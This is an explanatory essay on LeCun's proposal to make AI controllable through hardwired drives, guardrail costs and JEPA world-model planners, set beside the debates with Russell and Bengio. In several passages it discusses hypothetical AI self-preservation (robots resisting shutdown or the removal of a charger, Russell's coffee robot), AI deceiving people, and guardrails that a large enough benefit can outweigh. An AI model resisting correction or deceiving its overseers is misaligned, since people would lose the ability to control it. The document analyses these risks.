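# Human emotions and drives as a model for controllable AI

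## What emotions, drives and costs are

Human emotions and drives are one proposed model for building artificial intelligence that people can control. A drive such as hunger, or an emotion such as shame, pushes a person towards some actions and away from others, and doesn't have to be taught from scratch. Some researchers want to give machines a fixed, built-in score that would similarly make them seek some outcomes and avoid others.

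Researchers disagree about what the human case shows. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and one of the founders of modern machine learning, points to the emotions that make people sociable. In a post that Futurism quoted, he wrote that evolution hardwired humans to be a social species, and The Decoder reports that he sees hard-coded goals as a machine's counterpart of instincts. Critics cite contraception. Humans desire sex because it led to children, but many people now satisfy the desire while avoiding having children, and a machine might likewise satisfy its built-in score in ways that its designers never wanted. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, takes a third position in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that human kindness has some mechanism that a machine could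 in principle share, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write it as code.

### Drives, costs and rewards

A hardwired drive is a motivation that an animal's genes or a machine's designers fix in advance, so it doesn't depend on learning. Hunger is a well-studied example. A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, becomes more active the longer an animal goes without food. When researchers activate these cells artificially, the animal searches for food and eats intensely. When they silence the cells, it stops eating and can starve. The cells normally go quiet within seconds of the animal seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, yet the animal still eats a meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this to a long-lasting signal from the cells that continues to drive eating after they go quiet.

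A cost is a number that scores how bad a situation is for an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions. The agent acts to keep the number low. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the agent acts to keep it high. Pain is the simplest example of a cost, since it marks the present moment as bad and the animal pulls away. The number is an actual quantity in a machine's program, but for an animal it is a theorist's description of what many signals in the brain and body do together.

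One such theory makes the link between drive and reward exact. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines reward as the ability of an outcome to bring the body back towards its internal balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives the formulas for a single bodily quantity, such as the level of salt. Let *h\** be the level at which the body is in balance and *h* the present level. The cost of being out of balance is

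D(h) = |h\* − h|^(n/m)

where *n* and *m* set how steeply the cost climbs. If eating something raises the level by *K*, the reward is the fall in cost:

r = D(h) − D(h + K)

Suppose balance is at 10 and n/m is 2. An animal at level 6 that gains 3 units gets a reward of 15, because its cost drops from 16 to 1. An animal at level 3 gets a reward of 33 from the same 3 units, because its cost drops from 49 to 16. An animal already at 10 gets a reward of −9, because its cost rises from 0 to 9. The same food is therefore more rewarding to a more depleted animal, and a sated animal is better off not eating it.

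### Emotion as a function

In the functional sense, an emotion is an internal state that evaluates a present or expected situation and steers behaviour, whether or not the animal or machine feels anything.

Fear fits this definition well. An octopus squirts ink and shoots away from an immediate threat, but may camouflage itself when it only expects one. A mouse runs for its burrow in the first case and freezes in the second. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, uses such cases to place emotions between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate planning, which is too slow. Many kinds of input feed one central state, which coordinates many responses. In rodents, cells in a part of the midbrain become more active as a dark shape overhead grows larger, as an approaching hawk would. Once the signal is strong enough, other cells trigger either freezing or flight,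 depending partly on how close the animal is to shelter. In a crayfish's escape reflex, which lacks this central state, a few neurons fire and the animal moves the same way each time.

Researchers disagree about which states count as emotions. Adolphs excludes hunger, thirst and pain because they concern the state of the body rather than something in the surroundings. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, in passages that Byrnes quotes, counts pain and hunger as immediate emotions and adds that fear and elation may come from anticipating an outcome. In LeCun's usage, pain is a current cost and fear is a prediction of future cost. The functional definition is broad enough to allow both usages.

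Shame can also work as a forecast of lost standing. Landers and Sznycer (2022) argue in *The evolution of shame and its display* that shame evolved as a defence against being valued less by others, on whom early humans depended for food and protection. On their account, loss of standing triggers shame, and wrongdoing matters because it usually brings such a loss. People whom others exclude or mistreat often feel shame even when they know they have done nothing wrong.

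When someone is deciding whether to do something, the shame they expect to feel counts against doing it. In *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023) describe someone tempted to eat the last slices of pizza and leave a coworker none. The eater weighs the pleasure of the pizza against the harm the coworker's displeasure would do them, discounted by the chance that she finds out. To test how precisely people predict disapproval, the researchers gave 75 short scenarios to 76 Americans and 62 Indians. One group in each country rated how ashamed they would be if they were, say, yelling at a rock concert, on the metro or in a library. The other group rated how badly they would think of someone else who did it. The two sets of ratings were correlated, even among scenarios of similar seriousness. Because the situations were imagined, the results are evidence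 that people can predict disapproval, but weaker evidence about how they act when they are actually tempted.

*My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* notes that most researchers agree that animals have internal states that produce useful responses. Researchers still disagree about whether animals consciously feel those states. Adolphs sets that question aside, and we can do the same in the dispute over controllable machines, because it concerns only what a built-in evaluation makes a machine do. A machine could act on something like fear without feeling anything, and it could be dangerous even if it had rich feelings.

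A system can still fail to have emotions in the functional sense. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) sets two tests. The system must interpret situations in context, and its processing must reorganise in response, for example by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions. The paper concludes that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, falls short on the second test, although Anthropic speaks of Claude's "functional emotions". These tests are stricter than the definition above, which requires only an evaluation that steers behaviour.

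### Two processes that shaped human motives

Natural selection spread useful drives over generations because the genes that built them left more copies of themselves. These drives guide learning within a lifetime by making some results of action pleasant and others unpleasant.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how Byrnes maps this division onto the brain. In this theory, a "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds mostly fixed rules that evolved. A "learning subsystem", which includes the neocortex, starts with very little knowledge and builds up a picture of the world from experience. The steering subsystem supplies the signals that train it. Humans and squirrels have learning subsystems of much the same design, but different signals train them, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social skills, including deception. The details of the theory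 are far from validated, but a 2023 survey of the mouse brain offers some support. It found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would place a large stock of species-specific instructions.

The essay also explains that if animals were rewarded only for surviving and reproducing, the feedback would come too late to learn from, after an animal had died or gone a lifetime without offspring. Evolution instead produced many intermediate rewards, for food, warmth, play, exploration and company.

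The taste for sugar shows both processes. Infants like sweetness from birth. Newborns make more expressions of enjoyment for sugar water than for plain water or a bitter solution, according to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, and a sugar solution dulls pain well enough that clinicians give it to babies during immunizations.

This liking depends on particular genes, and a species can lose it. Cats are indifferent to sugar, though their other tastes work normally. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traces this indifference to one gene. In most mammals, two proteins join to form the sweetness receptor. In cats, the gene for one of them is missing 247 DNA letters, and the researchers found no sign that the gene still produces a protein. They found the same gap in six more domestic cats, a tiger and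 a cheetah. The gene has also accumulated other mutations, which suggests that natural selection no longer preserves it. Cats have to eat meat, so a taste for sugar would do little for them.

Learning then builds on the inborn liking. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes an experiment in which researchers offered mice sugar and a calorie-free sweetener in equally sweet solutions. Within 48 hours the mice preferred the sugar. When the researchers silenced a nerve pathway from the gut to the brainstem, the mice never acquired this preference but were still attracted to sweetness, so the inborn liking and the learned preference use different circuits.

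Other experiments separate taste from nourishment. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* describes a method in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another straight into its stomach, so researchers can vary the flavour and the food value independently. Animals can learn in this way to prefer a flavour that comes before nourishment, and *Learning of food preferences* adds that they rapidly learn to avoid one that comes before a stomach upset.

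Experience seems to change people's basic liking for sweetness very little. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity*, a 2026 review, reports no consistent evidence that eating sweet things makes children or adults like sweetness more in general, though the studies' methods differ too much for a firm conclusion.

### Fitness and proxies

Reproductive fitness is success in passing on copies of one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. A childless woman who helps to raise her sister's children adds to her own fitness. Natural selection favours only fitness, which an animal cannot taste or see.

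Animals pursue proxies for the real target. A proxy is something they can sense that usually went together with the target in the past. Sweetness was a proxy for energy because sweet foods reliably provided it. Energy was a proxy for fitness because well-fed animals lived longer and raised more young. Calorie-free sweeteners break the link between sweetness and energy. The mice that learned to prefer real sugar partly overcame this by relying on another proxy, the response of nerve cells in the gut, but those cells also respond to a sugar-like molecule that the body cannot use. Even a mouse that could detect calories perfectly would pursue them whether or not they led to offspring.

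### Two ways for a built-in cost to go wrong

A specification failure occurs when the built-in cost does not measure what its designers meant it to measure. Suppose a call-centre manager wants customers to get quick help and pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. Some staff start cutting callers off. They understand the pay scheme, but the manager chose the wrong thing to count.

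A learning failure occurs when the agent comes to pursue something other than what its built-in cost measures. For example, a miser may sit hungry in an unheated house with a fortune in the bank. Hunger and cold still register as bad, as they should, but because money relieved both for years, the miser has come to want the money itself.

The two failures need different remedies. A better pay scheme would fix the call centre, but improving the miser's sense of cold would not help, because it already works. A machine could have both failures at once. Byrnes thinks LeCun's proposal risks both, because in situations the designers did not anticipate, the fixed score might be wrong, and so might the forecasts of that score made by the learned part of the machine.

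The terms fit evolution only loosely. Natural selection had no intentions, so strictly speaking, a taste for sweetness could not fail to fulfill them. Describing saccharin as a specification failure treats fitness as if it were a designer's goal.

### What "controllable" means

A machine is controllable if the people responsible for it can direct, correct and stop it. Controllability is easy to confuse with sociability, kindness and predictability. A sociable agent seeks company and gets on well with others, but it may also deceive them, as many sociable con artists do. A kind agent cares how others fare, so it may refuse an order or resist being switched off while it believes that someone needs its help. A predictable agent behaves as expected, but it may still be impossible to stop, like the tides, which people can predict centuries ahead. An agent can also be controllable without being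 sociable, like a surly employee who always carries out instructions and stops when told.

LeCun's own proposal separates some of these qualities. He wants guardrails, which are costs or constraints that stop a machine from doing harm while it pursues its task. The Decoder lists subservience to humans, which concerns whether people can direct the machine, separately from empathy, which concerns whether it is kind.

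Shame shows that one emotion can bring one of the qualities without another. It makes people care what others think of them, which is a large part of being sociable. A person tempted to do something others would condemn may decide against it because they expect to feel ashamed. But as Leroux and colleagues point out, shame can also lead the person to do it in secret, so that others have no chance to object.

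## How a hardwired cost steers a planning machine

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions, scores those results with a cost, and acts on the plan with the lowest total. LeCun expects that making the whole system work will take many years. He credits almost all of the ideas to earlier researchers and presents his contribution as combining them. He later called such machines objective-driven AI.

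### Six modules and a planning loop

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from a kitchen counter while another person stands beside the counter. In LeCun's design, a perception module turns the robot's camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world, including the positions of the cup and the bystander. The estimate leaves out details that don't matter for the task, such as the pattern on the tiles.

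A world model then predicts which state would follow from a given action. LeCun considers this the most complex module, and designing and training it arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He proposes using a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a condensed description of the next state instead of every pixel of the next image. The world model must also be able to make more than one prediction, because the bystander might step left or right.

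The other four modules choose and organise the actions. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the cost module scores the states they would lead to. A short-term memory stores states with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for example by setting the perception module to look for cups. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

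To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their scores. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, and the cycle repeats until it settles on a low-cost sequence. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result, and makes a new plan. Engineers call this method model-predictive control. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means the machine can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost. The actor can then adjust the whole sequence to lower the cost, which is often quicker than trying out many sequences.

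Planning this way is still slow, so the design includes a faster mode for practised skills. A policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action, learns to copy the plans that the slow process found. The fast mode doesn't use the world model or the cost, so the hardwired cost shapes a practised movement only through the plans the policy copied. If a toddler wanders into the kitchen and none of those plans involved a toddler, no module scores the movement in advance unless the robot switches back to planning.

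### The formulas for the cost

The cost of a single state *s* is the sum of two parts, and each part is a weighted sum of its own terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

*C(s)* is the total cost of the state, which LeCun also calls its energy and compares to discomfort. *IC(s)* is the intrinsic cost, the part that learning cannot change. Each of its *k* terms represents one drive, such as hunger, and the term's weight *u* sets how much that drive counts. *TC(s)* is the trainable cost, or critic, and has *l* learned terms, each with a weight *v*.

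A plan leads through many states, so the cost module adds up their costs:

F(x) = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

Here *x* is what the sensors register at the start, *s₁* is the predicted state after the first action, and *T* is the number of steps in the plan. The world model predicts each state from the previous state and the action the robot would take there.

The critic estimates costs that would arrive after the plan ends. To train it, the machine retrieves an earlier state from memory, together with the intrinsic cost that it recorded some time later. It then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

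(IC(s_later) − TC(s_earlier))²

Suppose the robot once left its charging dock with a nearly empty battery and ran out of power twenty minutes later. After training on that memory, the critic gives a high cost to leaving the dock with a low battery, even if the plan covers only the next ten seconds. The critic also scores progress towards a subgoal that the configurator has set, such as having the cup in the gripper.

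### The drives and the machine's emotions

LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could register overloaded joints, dangerous heat, harmful chemicals and electrical hazards as something like pain or instinctive fear, and a low battery as something like hunger. Other drives would help the robot learn. A legged robot might get a low cost for standing up, and any robot might get one for meeting a new situation or having a visible effect on its surroundings.

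The social drives would make the robot seek human company and find praise from humans rewarding. The cost would fall when people nearby feel joy and rise when they feel pain, which LeCun compares to empathy in social animals. He also suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour.

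LeCun prefers this approach to programming each behaviour. A robot told to roll two metres forward and turn left will fail if someone has moved the table, whereas a robot that minimises a cost can look for another route. But he gives formulas only for combining the drives, not for computing each one. A gauge can measure a battery's charge, but the robot would have to recognise human pain before it could assign a cost to it.

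LeCun distinguishes immediate emotions such as hunger, which come from the intrinsic cost, from anticipatory ones such as fear, which come from the critic. The robot that leaves its dock with a low battery would be in a state like fear while the critic predicts trouble, and in a state like hunger once the battery is almost flat. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and reward, and the critic to part of the prefrontal cortex, though he calls these comparisons somewhat speculative. He is more definite that such machines "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". This is close to true by definition in the functional sense of emotion, because the cost evaluates situations and steers behaviour.

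### What stays fixed and what can change

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter the intrinsic cost, because the machine's behaviour might otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad. He doesn't explain how, but if learning could rewrite the cost, a robot with an empty battery could, for example, reduce its discomfort by learning to score an empty battery as comfortable. It would then have no reason to recharge.

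A ban on outside changes would also stop a thief or hacker from removing the robot's aversion to human pain. But taken literally, it would stop the robot's makers from correcting a drive they had got wrong, and being able to correct a machine is part of controlling it.

The drives are also less fixed than the word "immutable" suggests, because the configurator can change their weights *u* to shift the robot's focus. The formula for a drive stays the same, but a weight of zero would turn it off, and LeCun's equations set no minimum. He recommends limiting the configurator to simple changes of weight in the intrinsic cost, because more complicated adjustments might make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as guardrails. He allows the configurator much more flexibility in adjusting the critic.

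LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) separate the guardrails from the task. A task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, while immutable guardrail objectives score every predicted state. A plan that delivers the cup but hits the bystander on the way would therefore incur a guardrail cost. When the world model makes several predictions, the machine can plan for the average outcome or the worst one. For long tasks, LeCun uses several levels of planning, with guardrails at each. On a trip from New York to Paris, one level might choose between a taxi and a train to the airport, and a lower one might work out how to get down to the street.

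### Three ways to fetch a cup

The robot in the kitchen can reach straight past the bystander, go round them, or stay where it is. The invented numbers below score each plan on task (how late the cup arrives, with a large penalty if it never does), energy, and risk (the predicted chance, in percent, of hitting the bystander). Each score is a sum over the plan's predicted states. For example, reaching past the bystander has a risk of 4 because the chance of a collision is 3% as the arm swings out and 1% as it comes back.

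| Plan | Task | Energy | Risk | Total with risk weight 1 | Total with risk weight 3 | Total with risk weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach past | 2 | 1 | 4 | **7** | 15 | 83 |
| Go round | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | **12** | 29 |
| Stay put | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

The task and energy weights are both 1. If the risk weight is also 1, the robot reaches past the bystander. If the risk weight is 3, the robot goes round, because reaching past costs 2 + 1 + (3 × 4) = 15 and going round costs 6 + 3 + (3 × 1) = 12. If it is 20, the robot never fetches the cup. The choice changes at risk weights of 2 and 11. The designers have to decide how much delay a percentage point of risk is worth.

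Fixing the risk weight is not enough to stop the robot from reaching past the bystander, because its choice depends on the relative sizes of the weights. Suppose the designers lock the risk weight at 3, and the configurator then triples the task weight because the cup is urgent. The total cost is now 6 + 1 + 12 = 19 for reaching past, 18 + 3 + 3 = 24 for going round, and 60 for staying put. The robot reaches past the bystander again, even though the risk weight is still 3.

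If an absolute constraint replaces the risk term, so that the robot must reject any plan with a risk above 2%, the robot can't reach past. Of the other two plans, going round has the lower combined cost for task and energy, 9 against 20. Tripling the task weight raises these totals to 21 and 60, so the robot still goes round. No task weight can make it reach past.

A constraint can also leave the robot with nothing useful to do. If the limit were zero, the robot could only stay still, and even that would break the constraint if the bystander might walk into the stationary arm. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that tests of a planner report what it does when no plan meets the constraints.

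### What a weighted cost and a constraint can guarantee

A weighted cost limits risk, but the limit depends on how bad the alternatives are. With the original task weight, staying put has a cost of 20 and carries no risk, so the robot will not choose any plan with a total cost above 20. If the risk weight is 3 and no cost is negative, the chosen plan's risk cannot exceed about 6.7%, since 3 × 6.7 is about 20. But if the cost of failing to fetch the cup were 200, the same risk weight would allow about a 67% chance of hitting someone.

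LeCun writes in his slides that guardrail objectives "ensure safety" and that the machine minimises its objectives. But if a guardrail is just one more finite term in the total, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robot planners, noting that finite penalties do not guarantee that a robot will satisfy a constraint. A guardrail must be an absolute limit if no benefit is to outweigh it.

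Even an absolute limit applies only to the risk the machine predicts. If the world model estimates the risk of going round at 1% when it is really 10%, the plan will satisfy the 2% limit and still endanger the bystander.

Constraints also differ in what they limit. A common kind caps the average harm over many runs, but *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that this does not guarantee safety on any single run. A robot allowed an average of one unit of harm per trip could make 99 harmless trips and do 100 units of harm on the next. *Towards Safe World Models* describes stricter kinds. A cap on the probability of a violation requires probability estimates that can be trusted. A limit on the worst few percent of outcomes requires good estimates of rare events. A robust constraint must hold across a whole range of possible conditions, so someone has to justify the range.

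Kim and colleagues built a planner that allows for errors in its own predictions, and tested it on simulated parking. They added two networks to a JEPA world model. One converts the model's predictions into vehicle movements, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current camera image. The researchers then compared predicted and actual movements on drives held out of training, and used the errors to set a safety margin around every predicted path. The planner keeps only the part of a manoeuvre during which the vehicle could still brake to a safe stop, allowing for the margin.

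With a tractor-trailer, this check cut the share of unsafe attempts from 34.4% to zero and raised the share of successful ones from 60.4% to 82.3%. The full system had no violations in 288 trials across all the parking tests. The vehicle's real movement is mathematically guaranteed to stay within the margin with a probability that the designers choose, provided that new situations resemble those in which the researchers measured the errors. The researchers also assume that obstacles stay still while the plan runs, but a person in a kitchen may move.

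### What researchers have built

Between 2025 and late 2026, Meta and other groups published several planners built on JEPA. Most use only a distance to a goal as their cost, and none scores human company, praise or pain.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta system that controlled a robot arm on a tabletop. It first learned from general video and then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A user gives the system a picture of the result they want, and it converts the picture into a list of numbers, *z_goal*. It then searches for the actions that minimise

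‖z_predicted − z_goal‖₁

where *z_predicted* is the world model's forecast of the scene at the end of the plan, in the same numerical form. The bars mean that the system adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. In one test it tried 800 random actions, sampled new ones near the best of them, and went through ten such rounds, taking 16 seconds to choose each movement.

The researchers tested the arm in two labs that did not appear in its training recordings. It always reached the target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. The pick-and-place rates are higher partly because the researchers gave the system two extra pictures of intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the object.

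In LeCun's framework, this cost has a single term, which the system applies only to the last predicted state. The system has no intrinsic drives or guardrails. If the arm hit someone on its way to the cup, the collision would add nothing to the cost unless it changed how the final scene looked. The researchers did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because larger movements were unusual in the training data.

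Meta's next large system kept the same cost. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Given only one picture of the final result, a real robot arm grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often dropped the object.

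Other groups have worked on the predictions or on the measure of distance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which describes scenes as sets of separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of trials on simulated tasks such as rotating and placing objects, compared with 35.2% for a planner using Meta's V-JEPA 2.1. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports success rates between 82.2% and 100% on four simulated tasks, using a learned measure of distance on two of them. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) scores plans only by the distance between the final predicted state and a goal image. These planners also struggle to plan far ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that a world model of this kind guides planning reliably only when the target is close to the end of the predicted sequence.

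Some planners add a penalty for uncertain predictions. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), the cost in JEPA planners amounts to the distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty of this kind. The paper also finds that no current JEPA world model rewards a plan for the range of future states it would explore, which would be a form of curiosity.

Researchers have built curiosity into agents that use a different type of world model. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), separate drive modules score predicted events, and those scores train the part of the agent that explores. The modules also learn from experience, so their score for the same event can change. This suits curiosity, because a place stops being new once the agent has explored it, but it departs from LeCun's rule that learning must not change the drives.

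LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and launched AMI Labs, which is developing world models based on JEPA. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and was not the kind of startup that can release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no research results in its own name at the time. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report.

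## The argument from human emotions to controllable AI

No planner yet assigns a score to human company or human pain, so the case for controlling machines through built-in drives still rests on an argument from human nature. The argument has five premises and a conclusion, which LeCun has presented in pieces across articles, interviews and posts.

1. Objectives drive the behaviour of people and animals. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from 2019, LeCun said that people act to raise a level of "contentment" that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, compute. This premise is factual but loose, because a theorist can describe almost any behaviour as serving some objective.
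2. Evolution hardwired the basic human objectives. This is also factual, and the evidence is strong for drives such as hunger.
3. Some of those objectives make people live together and respond to one another. In a 2019 debate on Facebook, which Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces, LeCun wrote that the desire for social acceptance gives people further goals that make them behave well. This is a factual claim too, but researchers can dispute how much good behaviour the social drives explain.
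4. Designers can choose a machine's objectives and leave out the drive to dominate. "We set their goals," LeCun told TIME in January 2024. That a machine will pursue the goals its designers meant is an engineering promise. Critics contest the further claim that such a machine would have no reason to seek power.
5. Designers can also edit the objectives later, which nobody can do to a person. LeCun wrote in the Facebook debate that machines will be easier to hold to their objectives "since we can physically modify their firmware", meaning their built-in software. Engineers can certainly rewrite software. That they will know what to change, and will still be able to change it, is another engineering promise.
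6. Machines should therefore be easier to govern than people. LeCun expects it to be "much, much easier". Critics contest this conclusion, because both promises would have to hold even for machines more capable than their designers.

### From no human drives to chosen ones

Early on, while he ran Facebook's AI lab, LeCun said that machines would show violence or jealousy only if people explicitly built those traits in, according to City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to*. He also told the BBC that engineers would not give robots the human drives for food, power, reproduction and self-preservation.

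In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, LeCun responded to a hypothetical case in which AI causes harm without any human failing. A hedge fund's program, told to maximise returns, buys a large amount of food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that society already has rules and laws to stop profit-seeking companies from wrecking the economy, and that the same would apply to AI. He relied on outside restraints and did not mention any drive inside the machine.

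LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the fullest version of this early argument in 2019, in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, so every intelligent animal also has survival instincts. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank, so people have come to associate intelligence with the urge to dominate. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it can be intelligent without any instinct to survive, and can serve whatever goals people set.

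On the podcast that same year, LeCun outlined an early version of the intrinsic cost and the critic. His "punchline" was that there would be no autonomous intelligence without emotions. The 2022 design described above then gave robots counterparts of hunger, pain and empathy.

He has always proposed leaving out the drive to dominate, but his position on self-preservation has changed. Hunger and pain give a robot a built-in reason to protect itself, which is roughly what he told the BBC that engineers would not provide. This need not make the robot hard to switch off. If its owner shuts it down with a full battery, hunger gives it no reason to resist, because it loses no charge. Hunger does give it a reason to resist if the owner takes away its charger, so the designers have to make sure that obedience outweighs hunger.

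Since then, emotions and guardrails have become central to how he describes future machines. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports that around the start of 2025 he called emotions an "inseparable component of their design". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records his call in Paris that February for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted them with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which developers make safer through further training, called fine-tuning. The Decoder reports that in a debate in late 2025 with Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, he compared hard-coded guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans. He also expected machines to have a kind of morality that would depend on the goals and guardrails people chose. Brown warned that AI systems might develop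 goals of their own and deceive people.

In his argument, LeCun therefore uses human nature both to explain why people wrongly expect machines to want power and as a model for the drives that would keep machines safe. He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, that a machine with hardwired objectives "by construction" could not produce an output that breaks its guardrails. But no human inhibition is that reliable. People have inhibitions against hurting others and sometimes override them when they are angry, drunk or under orders. Any such guarantee therefore has to come from the engineering.

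### Orangutans and the drive to dominate

LeCun's favourite evidence that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate is the orangutan. He told TIME in 2023 that the desire to dominate belongs to social, hierarchical species. Orangutans are not social, he said, so they have no such desire, and "we can be smart, like orangutans, without having any desire to dominate". In 2024 he added that the drive would be useless to them. He also said that the most intelligent people seldom want to lead.

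LeCun's 2019 article with Zador gave a more complicated picture. Orangutans live mostly alone, but males occasionally fight over females. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. On that account, social life does not produce the drive, since female elephants, the most sociable of these animals, are among the least interested in rank.

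Either explanation is consistent with LeCun's claim that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal want power. The difference between them matters more when designers copy human social drives. If the wish for rank comes with sociability, a machine that seeks human company and praise might also compete for status. The female elephants are intelligent and sociable but have no clear order of rank, which suggests that the two can be separated. This makes them a closer model than the orangutan for the machine LeCun wants.

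LeCun has also proposed copying a human drive to submit. In posts that Harrison Dupré quotes in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, LeCun wrote that evolution gave humans drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants would have only the drive to submit. He added that political, business and military leaders often direct staff who are smarter than they are. Some readers objected that people had used similar claims about natural hierarchy to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun replied that hierarchies plainly exist in human societies, but that this doesn't make any of them natural or preordained.

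The comparison with leaders and their staff is weaker than it looks. A clever adviser may obey a less clever minister because the minister can fire them, or because they want the salary or believe in the work. These reasons don't require a drive to submit, and a machine might have none of them.

TIME's interviewer also objected in 2024 that the people who end up in power are those with an urge to dominate, and that humans, who have that urge, became the dominant species while orangutans did not. Both objections could apply even if most intelligent agents are harmless, because they concern the effect of the few that aren't. LeCun replied that people would build machines to be subservient, and that if someone built a dangerous one, smarter and better-behaved machines would defeat it, much as police deal with criminals.

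The orangutan example also doesn't show whether a machine would seek power as a means to another goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the Facebook debate that a robot sent for coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

### Editing a machine and governing a person

In the same debate, LeCun compared designing a machine's objectives to raising children and writing laws. Parents and lawmakers can give a person reasons not to take someone else's bicycle, such as the fear of punishment or of losing friends, but they can't remove the wish for it. He called these reasons extrinsic objectives because they act on a person from outside. Engineers could change a machine's intrinsic objective directly. Doctors can partly do this to people, for example with drugs that reduce appetite, but nobody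 can rewrite a drive directly in the brain.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed that people have much more control over machines than over other people. But he thought future systems might be intelligent enough to defeat attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. Bengio answered that the trained models already used as judges in machine learning tend to be biased, and researchers still had much to learn about teaching machines moral objectives.

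LeCun gave Facebook as an example of quick correction. The company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. This is good evidence that an operator can replace an objective that turns out badly. As Russell pointed out, it is also evidence that a company can install the wrong objective in a very powerful system and discover the mistake only after using the system on a huge number of people.

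Editing would also take more than changing a line of code. Suppose a household robot's pain detector overlooks people who suffer silently, and its makers correct the detector. The critic and the fast policy both learned from the old detector's scores, so they would keep its mistake until the makers retrained them. LeCun did allow for retraining in his 2019 posts, where he wrote that a machine's objective should have a trainable part so that its handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting its code.

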